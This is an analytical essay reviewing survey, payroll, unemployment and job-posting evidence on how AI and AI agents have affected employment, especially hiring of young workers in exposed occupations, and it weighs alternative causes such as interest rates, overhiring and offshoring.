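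Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten employees each and one with 410. Only the large firm uses AI, and only 100 of its employees do. Then 10% of firms use AI, 82% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 20% of workers use it themselves. Any of these figures might appear in a headline as "AI adoption".

When Bonney and colleagues weight the Census Bureau's answers by employment, as the Atlanta Fed does, the rate of AI use rises from 18% to 32%. This closes less than a quarter of the earlier gap with the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Most of the rest must come from differences in who answers and how they understand the question. About one in ten Census respondents don't know whether their business uses AI. Allen suggests that others may still count only substantial use, as the question's old wording encouraged, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

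Payment records avoid some of these problems. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in data from Ramp, a business-spending company, paid for an AI product in September 2026, more than twice the Census rate. Ramp's customers probably use more technology than the average American firm, and some may be paying for subscriptions that nobody uses. The measure also misses free tools.

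The plans firms report in surveys can also differ from what they later do. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use in the Census survey with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reports. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the forecasts were much more accurate. Just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

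### The PC and the internet

Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index in Business Data Solutions' *Enterprise AI Adoption*. The comparison favours AI, because a household had to buy an expensive machine to use a PC, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The 53% figure also counts private use and includes people who have only used a chatbot.

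According to the same summary, agent deployment is in single digits in nearly all business functions. A fair comparison would be between agents and technologies that firms had to reorganise around, such as accounting software or office networks, using the same measure of adoption for both.

### What executives expect for headcount

In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of respondents said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 2.0% said it had reduced it, according to Tabarrok. The figures two years earlier were almost the same. Both sets of figures seem to cover only firms that use AI, since 5.4% reported a change in the earlier survey, when only about 5% of all firms used it. The percentages count firms rather than jobs, so a few large cuts could outweigh many small increases.

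McKinsey's survey gives a less stable picture. It asks organisations that use AI how much the technology has changed, or will change, their number of employees over a year. It counts a change of less than 3% as little or no change.

| Effect of AI on headcount | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
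| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

The number of organisations that reported cuts was less than half the number that had expected them. Not everyone answered in both years, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who did. Respondents also overestimated increases, which suggests that they expected AI to change staffing faster than it did. If reported cuts fall short of expected cuts by the same proportion this time, about 17% of organisations will report cuts in 2027. That could be too low, because the agents available in 2026 are much better than those of mid-2025.

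The survey could also miss some of the effect. A company that would have increased its staff by 10% without AI but stayed the same size may report no change, although AI reduced its employment by about as much as if it had laid off 10% of its staff. Anthropic's interviews with its customers suggest that companies forgo hiring much more often than they lay people off.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. A British research council, a foundation and a Stanford programme funded the work.

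Over the next three years, these executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs in a firm of 1,000 people. In terms of the earlier bookkeeping example, they expect demand to absorb only about half of the productivity gain. McKinsey's respondents expect a much larger fall in employment, averaging about 3% in a single year if we count each answer as the middle of the chosen range and changes above 20% as 25%. McKinsey surveyed only organisations that use AI, and over a third of its respondents work for very large ones, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

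Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, at two regional Federal Reserve banks and Duke University, found that larger American companies expected AI to shrink their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest growth. They also found that routine clerical jobs were declining relative to skilled technical ones, but they found little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment.

Employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a decrease. Executives know more about hiring plans, but in McKinsey's surveys, people answering for their companies have recently predicted more AI-related cuts than took place.

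## Payroll and unemployment data

Executives may misjudge how AI has changed their staffing, but payroll records show how many people their firms employ. The records don't show why employment changed, so economists compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, and check whether employment in the two groups diverged after AI tools arrived. It did among young American workers, but economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused and how far it extends beyond the firms in the best-known study.

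### The payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed millions of workers through the monthly records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then tracked employment by age in each group from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

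By September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and risen by 6% to 9% among older workers. The study's headline figure, published in November 2025, is a 16% fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes at each firm. This relative decline includes growth in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these jobs disappeared.

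The economists allowed for changes at each firm because job cuts made for other reasons can look like an effect of AI. Suppose high interest rates lead a software company to cut its young staff by 20% in every occupation, while a supermarket chain cuts nobody. Most of the software company's young staff have jobs exposed to AI, and most of the supermarket's don't. The two firms' combined figures would show a steeper fall in exposed jobs than in other jobs, even if AI had no effect. Comparing jobs within each firm would show no difference, because the software company cut both kinds by the same percentage.

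This method can't control for a cause that affects one kind of occupation at every firm. For example, if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, all firms might hire fewer of them for jobs that need a degree, and many of those jobs are exposed to AI.

### The August 2026 update

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10).

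The 19% figure doesn't adjust for changes at each firm, so comparing it with the earlier 16% doesn't show how much the shortfall grew. Measured the same way as the 19% figure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

The estimates within firms have become less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing occupations. Under the first version's rules for selecting firms, the relative decline in the most exposed group fell from about 11% to 5% and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). In the next most exposed group, the decline rose from 10% to 12% and is still significant. The current estimates within firms are smaller than the 16% figure, so that figure is best quoted with this caveat.

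The employment gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence pointing to AI in particular. Using Anthropic's data, they separated occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it as a helper. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Where people used Claude more as a helper, employment showed no clear change for young workers and grew slightly faster for workers over 40. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that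 use Claude most.

The timing is less consistent with agents being the cause. The shortfall grew by an average of about 0.5 percentage points a month from November 2022 to July 2025 and about 0.4 points a month over the next 11 months. Agent use on OpenRouter rose more than sixtyfold between September 2025 and June 2026. If agents were already replacing many junior workers, the shortfall would probably have started to grow faster. But firms may need more time to change their hiring, since many recruit graduates months in advance.

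The sample also differs from the wider economy. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They conflict mainly in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Part of the conflict comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. The payroll study is therefore better evidence about the office industries where agents are spreading fastest than about young workers in general.

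### Unemployment and the mix of jobs

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly ever appear in Claude's usage data, such as cooks and lifeguards. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

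The study's method could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. It would have detected a white-collar recession as severe as the one of 2007 to 2009, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%. It could have missed a rise of half a point.

They did find a sign of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25. The share starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2% a month. The rate for exposed occupations was about 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such decline. Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate the slowdown in hiring, but it does have a commercial reason to publicise the finding that unemployment has not risen.

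Slower hiring can account for much of the payroll gap without any layoffs. If firms employ 100 young people in exposed jobs and 40% of them leave or turn 26 each year, hiring 40 replacements a year keeps the number at 100. Hiring 14% fewer, or about 34, reduces the number to 94 after one year and eventually to 86. In the long run, employment falls by the same percentage as hiring, so a 14% fall in hiring and a 19% shortfall in employment are similar in size.

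The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations, on the theory that any important restructuring by AI would change the shares of people doing each kind of work. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, EconoTimes reports. The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted in line with AI's arrival either. An International Labour Organization review in June reached a similar conclusion about large-scale displacement, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

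Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, September 2026) tested this with data for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

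*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by subject. Those from the most AI-exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. That could explain why graduates earn less while base pay in the ADP data hardly changes. For example, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less without any change in programmers' salaries.

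These results don't necessarily conflict with Fairlie and Wu's. Graduates who take worse jobs don't count as unemployed, and an average for all graduates can hide losses in a few subjects. And if the problem had built up gradually since 2023, the summer of 2026 wouldn't stand out.

### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Neither American approach shows whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, office clerks and software developers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

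Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for people who had adopted chatbots and for similar people who had not. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. This was true even of daily users. One reason may be that users spent the time they saved on other tasks, as 85% of them said they did.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their employment or hiring of young people more than other workplaces did. If chatbots were directly replacing junior staff, employment should have fallen more where employers encouraged chatbot use. The Danish finding is the strongest evidence against the view that AI caused the gap.

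This evidence is less decisive than it looks because the comparison group also used chatbots. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. At the most supportive workplaces, the figures were 93% and 28%. Employers without chatbots may also have hired less because they expected to need fewer people later. The records end in December 2024, before Claude Code and Codex came out, so they can't be used to measure how agents affect hiring.

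Other researchers have found that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI also weakened in Britain from 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Since the pattern appears in several countries, a purely American cause is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Call centres

Call centres are a useful case because chatbots were doing some of their work before agents arrived. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

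The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow at about the same rate as other office work. After ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the difference. Of the call-centre workers there who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

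In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Its trade association reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times. The association counts more kinds of work than call centres, and Revelio uses online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may lack or not keep up to date. Both sources could be right if the Philippines is gaining a larger share of a shrinking world total.

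Even a fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is modest, given how long AI has been able to do part of the work. Companies that provide customer support expect larger changes. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

### A large gap in a small group

The findings from ADP, Anthropic and Yale can all be correct, because even a severe fall in hiring of young workers hardly changes total employment. The table shows a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people. The growth rates for young workers come from the payroll study, and older workers' employment grows by 6% in both kinds of job.

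| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed jobs | 400 | 356 | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, other jobs | 400 | 440 | +10% |
| Older, exposed jobs | 4,200 | 4,452 | +6% |
| Older, other jobs | 5,000 | 5,300 | +6% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,548 | +5.5% |

The number of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace. But total employment in exposed jobs grows by 4.5%, and these jobs' share of the workforce falls only from 46.0% to 45.6%. That decline would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary shift in the mix of occupations.

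The shortfall comes to 84 people. If all of them were unemployed, the overall unemployment rate would be 0.8 percentage points higher, but many would have found other work or stayed in education. Those looking for their first job would not count towards unemployment in exposed occupations, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job.

Because of the same arithmetic, the payroll study supports only limited conclusions about white-collar work as a whole. It shows that exposed occupations have become harder to enter, while most people already in them have kept their jobs. The think tank Brookings goes further in a review, calling even claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too cautious about whether young people's employment has fallen, since the fall appears in several datasets, but the caution seems reasonable about the cause.

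### Interest rates, overhiring and offshoring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and firms that borrow to grow often stop hiring when rates rise. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differed in their exposure to AI but were otherwise similar. The table gives their estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms in the data since 2018.

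| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth, most exposed jobs relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points, weak evidence |
| All three | −8 points, not significant |

Interest rates make no difference in this test. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

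Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half. Graduates in general may have had a separate problem, such as lost learning during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from books, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there are few jobs with similar education but different exposure to compare. However, among occupations where few people have degrees, young workers also did worse in the more exposed ones, so a problem confined to graduates is not the whole explanation.

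The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the decline to weak hiring rather than layoffs and accept that interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may have contributed. The decline began more than two years before the release of Claude Code 2.0, so agents can't have started it.

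A fall of about 2% in white-collar jobs seems to conflict with the growth in exposed occupations in the ADP data. But the two groups of jobs aren't identical, and the ADP sample contains only firms that survived from 2021 to 2026. Such firms tend to grow faster than average, so the payroll study may understate losses among experienced workers.

Removing technology companies from the data narrows the gap for young workers only slightly, and removing computer occupations makes almost no difference, which is evidence against overhiring by those companies as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also traced employment back to 2018. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the remaining 17 took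 relative employment below its earlier level.

Overhiring could still have a delayed effect. People who joined in 2021 are now experienced staff, and fewer workers are leaving their jobs, so firms have fewer vacancies for newcomers. A general hiring freeze would hit occupations exposed to AI harder because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after university. But the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, so the freeze probably explains only part of it.

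Offshoring has a similar effect on American payrolls. If a company hires a graduate in Manila instead of Chicago, ADP records one fewer young American worker whether or not the company uses AI. But even among on-site jobs, which are hard to move abroad, young workers did worse in occupations more exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't be the only cause. It also can't explain the worldwide fall in call-centre staff, because moving a job between countries doesn't change the total.

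AI may encourage offshoring, in which case the two explanations overlap. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An American call-centre worker could then lose a job to an AI-assisted worker overseas, without AI having automated the job.

Remote work is the least settled of the rival explanations. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work mostly disappeared, so the result seems to depend on the data. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

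Together, these tests make it unlikely that interest rates, overhiring or offshoring alone produced the American gap. AI could have caused anything from a small part of the gap to most of it.

### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. For comparison, Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that total unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job.

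McCrory said in July 2026 that he saw no significant impact, but this doesn't disprove Amodei's forecast, because its five-year range doesn't end until May 2030. Such a wide range makes the forecast hard to disprove before then.

The payroll gap gives a rough idea of the pace Amodei's forecast requires. If AI caused the whole 19% shortfall and the gap kept growing by four points every 11 months, it would reach 50% in about seven years, in 2033. To reach 50% by May 2030, it would have to grow nearly twice as fast. That is possible, given how quickly agents are improving, but losing half the jobs outright would take longer, because employment in the exposed occupations has fallen by only 11% so far.

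## Job postings and the arrival of agents

The payroll gap among young workers opened years before most firms had useful agents, so it can't show what effect agents have had. Job postings respond faster than payrolls, because a firm that decides to hire less stops advertising before its headcount falls much. In November 2026, Borri and colleagues used postings to separate the effect of agents from that of AI in general. They found that firms whose share prices tend to rise when agent use grows quickly later advertised fewer jobs.

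### Reading exposure from share prices

No public data show how much work agents do at each American company, so Borri and colleagues infer each firm's exposure from the stock market. They start with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter, which they call the agentic factor. It is very volatile, with a standard deviation of about 36%. For each firm, they then fit an equation to the latest 26 weeks of share prices:

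return on the firm's shares = a + b × growth in agentic tokens + c × return on the stock market + other influences.

The number b is the firm's agentic beta. It is positive if the firm's shares do better than the market's movements would predict in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast, and negative if they do worse. Borri and colleagues recalculate the betas every month and standardize them so that the average firm scores zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

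A high beta means that investors treat faster growth in agent use as good news for the firm, perhaps because they expect the firm to save on labour. Beta doesn't measure how many agents the firm runs. A software company that is losing customers to agents could have a very low beta, even though agents affect it a great deal.

The postings come from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from employers' websites and job boards and removes duplicates. Borri and colleagues matched the names of employers, brands and subsidiaries to listed parent companies, and kept the 1,784 companies that averaged at least eight postings a month in 2024. These companies account for 34.8 million postings between January 2022 and July 2026, about 18% of all American postings in the data.

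### Fewer postings below senior level

The first test uses each firm's beta at the end of a month to predict how its job postings later change relative to the previous three months. Among firms in the same industry with similar size, finances and recent share performance, one standard deviation more exposure is associated with posting growth that is 2.11% lower over six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The 95% confidence interval for the six-month figure is about 0.7% to 3.5%.

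The second test uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed their measure of each firm's exposure three days earlier, so that share-price reactions to the release could not affect it. Over the next six months, firms with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73% lower growth in job postings (interval about 1.6% to 7.8%). The difference was largest in January 2026 and still present in June.

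Borri and colleagues also measure firms' general exposure to AI with a second beta, based on growth in total tokens, spending and active users. By itself, this beta predicts lower posting growth only over nine months, and the link disappears once they include the agentic beta. However, the two betas have a correlation of about 0.6, so many firms score high or low on both.

The table breaks down the results for the six months after the release. All the estimates control for general AI exposure, and doing so lowers the overall figure from 4.73% to 4.15%.

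| Type of posting | Posting growth per standard deviation of exposure | Distinguishable from zero at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.15% | Yes |
| Senior titles | −0.39% | No |
| All other titles | −4.54% | Yes |
| Junior titles | −4.97% | Yes |
| Six or more years' experience required | +1.49% | No |
| Up to five years' experience required | −4.87% | Yes |
| Use of AI tools expected | −0.17% | No |
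| Use of AI tools not mentioned | −5.23% | Yes |

Junior postings did not fall significantly more than the rest. About four fifths of postings have titles that are neither clearly junior nor clearly senior, and these must account for most of the decline. The result is therefore better described as senior postings holding up better than others than as entry-level postings collapsing.

Advertised pay at the more exposed firms rose by 0.6% per standard deviation of exposure over six months, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Part of any rise could come from a change in the mix of jobs advertised. If senior jobs make up 11% of postings and pay twice as much as the others, cutting the other postings by 4.5% raises average pay by about 0.3% without changing anyone's salary.

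### What one standard deviation means for a firm

The average company in the sample posts about 334 jobs a month, or 2,006 in six months. A company with exposure one standard deviation above the average would have posted about 93 fewer jobs in the six months after the release than a similar company with average exposure, based on the 4.73% estimate. The difference is 82 jobs using the estimate that allows for general AI exposure, and 42 using the first test.

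Suppose the company has 20,000 employees and a fifth of them leave each year. Replacing them would take 2,000 hires in six months. If each missing posting meant one missing hire, the workforce would be about 0.5% smaller at the end of that period, a change few people inside the company would notice.

The estimate is also small compared with the usual swings in hiring. In the three months after the release, average postings fell by roughly 14% to 17% in every quartile of firms, from the least exposed to the most. Without other controls, agentic exposure explains only about 1% of the variation in posting growth between firms.

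The study only compares firms with each other, so multiplying 4.73% by all American job postings would not give a national total. Suppose highly exposed firms now post 95 jobs each and less exposed firms post 100. Agents may have removed five postings at each highly exposed firm and none at the others, removed ten at each highly exposed firm and five at each less exposed one, or added five at each less exposed firm and changed nothing at the highly exposed ones. The comparison gives a difference of five in all three cases. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The sample also leaves out private companies, which may be hiring the people that listed companies no longer want.

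### Whether the betas measure agents

The betas for the Claude Code test are estimated from share prices between April and September 2025. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.6 trillion in April to 1.5 trillion in May, then fell to 0.8 trillion in June, so a few weeks probably influence the betas heavily. In the same weeks, American shares were recovering from President Trump's tariff announcements. The equation removes the movement of the market as a whole, but an importer whose shares recovered faster than the market could still get a high agentic beta, and tariffs rather than agents might then have reduced its hiring.

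If tariffs had caused the drop in postings, high-beta firms should have started to post fewer jobs before October, but Borri and colleagues found no significant difference in any month from January 2024 until the release. They also repeated the analysis with the growth of tokens that did not involve a tool call, and found no clear link with postings. When they controlled for standard stock-market factors, such as firm size and profitability, the first test's six-month estimate fell to as little as 1.46% but remained statistically significant.

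*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, a companion study (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), includes a more direct test for general enthusiasm about technology. Shares with high exposure to general AI use outperformed those with low exposure by 0.60 percentage points a week, but controlling for semiconductor shares cut this to 0.35. A good part of what the general AI beta measures is therefore shared with chipmakers. The same test on the agentic beta would show how far the postings result depends on the AI boom in the stock market.

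To check whether the agentic beta is related to AI agents, Borri and colleagues searched companies' later regulatory filings for mentions of them. Companies with one standard deviation more exposure were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents in the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. Managers' mentions of agents on investor calls showed a similar increase. The link is weak, though, and a company can talk about agents without using them.

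A 26-week window is also short. If a firm's weekly return varies by five percentage points for reasons unrelated to the market or to agents, the standard error of its estimated response to a typical swing in agent use is 5/√26, or about one percentage point a week. Even in health, the industry with the most negative exposure, the average response is about half a point. Many individual firms must therefore have the wrong score.

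Random error of this kind usually makes a true relationship look weaker. If half the variation in the betas were noise, the effect of one standard deviation of true exposure would be 6.7% instead of 4.73%. Borri and colleagues also tried windows of 20 to 34 weeks and got six-month estimates of 1.5% to 2.3% in the first test. But those windows overlap heavily, and the six-month test covers only about seven starting months, so the two tests are far from independent.

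The pattern across jobs and industries is harder to explain. If agents were doing the work that firms stopped advertising, postings should have fallen most in office jobs and at technology companies. Yet after the release, postings fell by 2.8% per standard deviation in production and transport, and by 2.3% to 2.7% in the two groups that contain most office jobs. Postings fell by 6.7% at health companies but showed no clear decline at technology and telecom companies. The effect was also not reliably larger in occupations that other researchers rate as highly exposed to AI.

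Borri and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is widespread. But agents can't do jobs such as driving a lorry, so the beta could also reflect a firm's general prospects or its managers' plans to cut costs. Firms that froze hiring for all jobs to pay for agents would produce the same pattern, but the data can't show whether many did.

The decline doesn't grow steadily with exposure either. Over nine months, postings rose by about 7% at the least exposed quarter of firms and fell by 0.5% to 1.6% in each of the other three quarters. These averages don't adjust for industry, but they suggest that much of the result comes from unusually strong hiring at firms with very low betas. The reasons for that hiring may matter as much as the effect of agents at the other firms.

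Exposure to agents that run on closed models, such as Claude, predicts fewer postings, while exposure to agents that run on freely downloadable models does not. Perhaps only the best agents affect hiring. But the weekly growth rates of the two kinds are almost unrelated, so those rates may partly reflect OpenRouter's customers switching between models. Those customers may also differ from the companies in the sample.

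### From postings to hires

One posting may lead to several hires or none. The number of postings also depends on how many people leave. If the share of staff who leave the 20,000-person company each year falls from 20% to 19%, it needs 5% fewer replacements to keep the same headcount. A fall in resignations that small could explain the whole Claude Code estimate. This is plausible because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave.

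In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) combined online résumés with job postings for about 281,000 American firms and could track hires, departures and headcount separately. They found that junior postings and junior employment fell together at firms that adopted AI. Fewer juniors left these firms, but junior hiring fell by considerably more, so the number of juniors shrank. Postings therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to the direction of hiring, though not to the number of jobs lost.

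### Firms that recruited people to install AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger also measure adoption more directly than a share price does. They searched 199 million job postings for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 for jobs that involved building generative AI into the employer's own work. They count the 10,433 firms with at least one such posting as adopters. Adopters make up 3.7% of firms in the data but 16% of employment.

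Junior employment (jobs the data provider grades as entry or junior level) followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, the pattern missing from Borri and colleagues' results. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and that trend did not change direction.

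Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such job before 2023, so about 5% of the adopters had done so when junior employment began to fall. This timing raises doubt about whether adoption caused the decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms slowed junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. But adopters are also larger than other firms and more often in information or professional services, where overhiring during the pandemic could have had the same effect. The result barely changes when juniors are compared with seniors at the same firm and with juniors at other firms in the same industry, so overhiring is less likely to be the full explanation.

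A second analysis avoids most of the timing problem by measuring time from each firm's first posting. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence that the decline is connected to adoption, although a firm may decide to install AI and hire fewer juniors as part of the same plan. The data end in March 2025, so neither analysis provides much evidence about today's agents.

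The Danish study of chatbots found no such difference between workplaces that encouraged staff to use them and those that did not. Recruiting someone to build AI into the company's processes is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, so both results could be right.

### Agreement on seniority, disagreement on totals

Growth in some jobs can offset losses in others at the same firm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found this for AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Demand fell for the tasks most exposed to AI, but firms that adopted it became more productive and hired more people overall, so the net effect on employment was modest.

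Hampole and colleagues also found that demand for workers holds up better when AI exposure is concentrated in a few tasks than when it is spread across all of them. Suppose AI can do 30% of the work in two jobs. In the first, it does three of ten tasks completely, and the worker can shift to the other seven. In the second, it does 30% of every task, which leaves no unaffected tasks to shift to.

Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, divide jobs by the kind of work instead of seniority. Demand and skill requirements fell in jobs made up of structured mental tasks and rose in jobs where people work with AI. The study covers nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025, according to SUFE's *Enhance or Eliminate?*, and found the largest reductions in finance and technology. Borri and colleagues found no clear effect at technology companies, perhaps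 because many had cut back before September 2025.

| Study | Period of the main results | Where demand fell | Where it held up or rose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | October 2025 to June 2026 | Non-senior postings | Senior postings | Fewer postings at exposed firms |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 2015 to March 2025 | Junior jobs | Senior jobs | Depends on senior growth |
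| Hampole and colleagues | 2010 to 2023 | Exposed tasks | Other work at adopters | Little change |
| Zakerinia and colleagues | 2019 to March 2025 | Structured mental work | Work done together with AI | Losses and gains |

Senior jobs have held up better than junior ones in both studies that measure seniority. Their percentages aren't comparable, because one is per standard deviation of a stock-market measure and the other compares adopters with everyone else.

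Hosseini and Lichtinger's result is compatible with either a rise or a fall in total employment. Juniors make up about 41% of staff at firms that adopted AI, so a 9% fall in junior employment removes 3.7% of all jobs at those firms. If AI also raised senior employment by about 6%, the total would not change. Across the whole sample, the lost junior jobs would equal about 0.6% of employment, assuming that firms without AI were unaffected.

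Borri and colleagues found lower total postings, with no sign of offsetting growth after nine months. Hampole and colleagues had 13 years of data, enough time for adopters to win customers and expand. Agents may also differ from the earlier technology, which mostly made predictions that people then acted on.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared occupations instead of firms and found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for individual firms, because exposed workers may be moving to employers that use less AI. Workers in their survey estimated, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years.

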